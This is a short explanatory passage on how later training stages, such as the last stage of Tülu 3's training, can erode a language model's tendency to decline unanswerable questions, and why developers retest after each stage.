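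Later training can also undo a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions, as the last stage of Tülu 3's training did for most kinds of them. A developer who trains a model to decline such questions therefore needs to retest it after every later stage.
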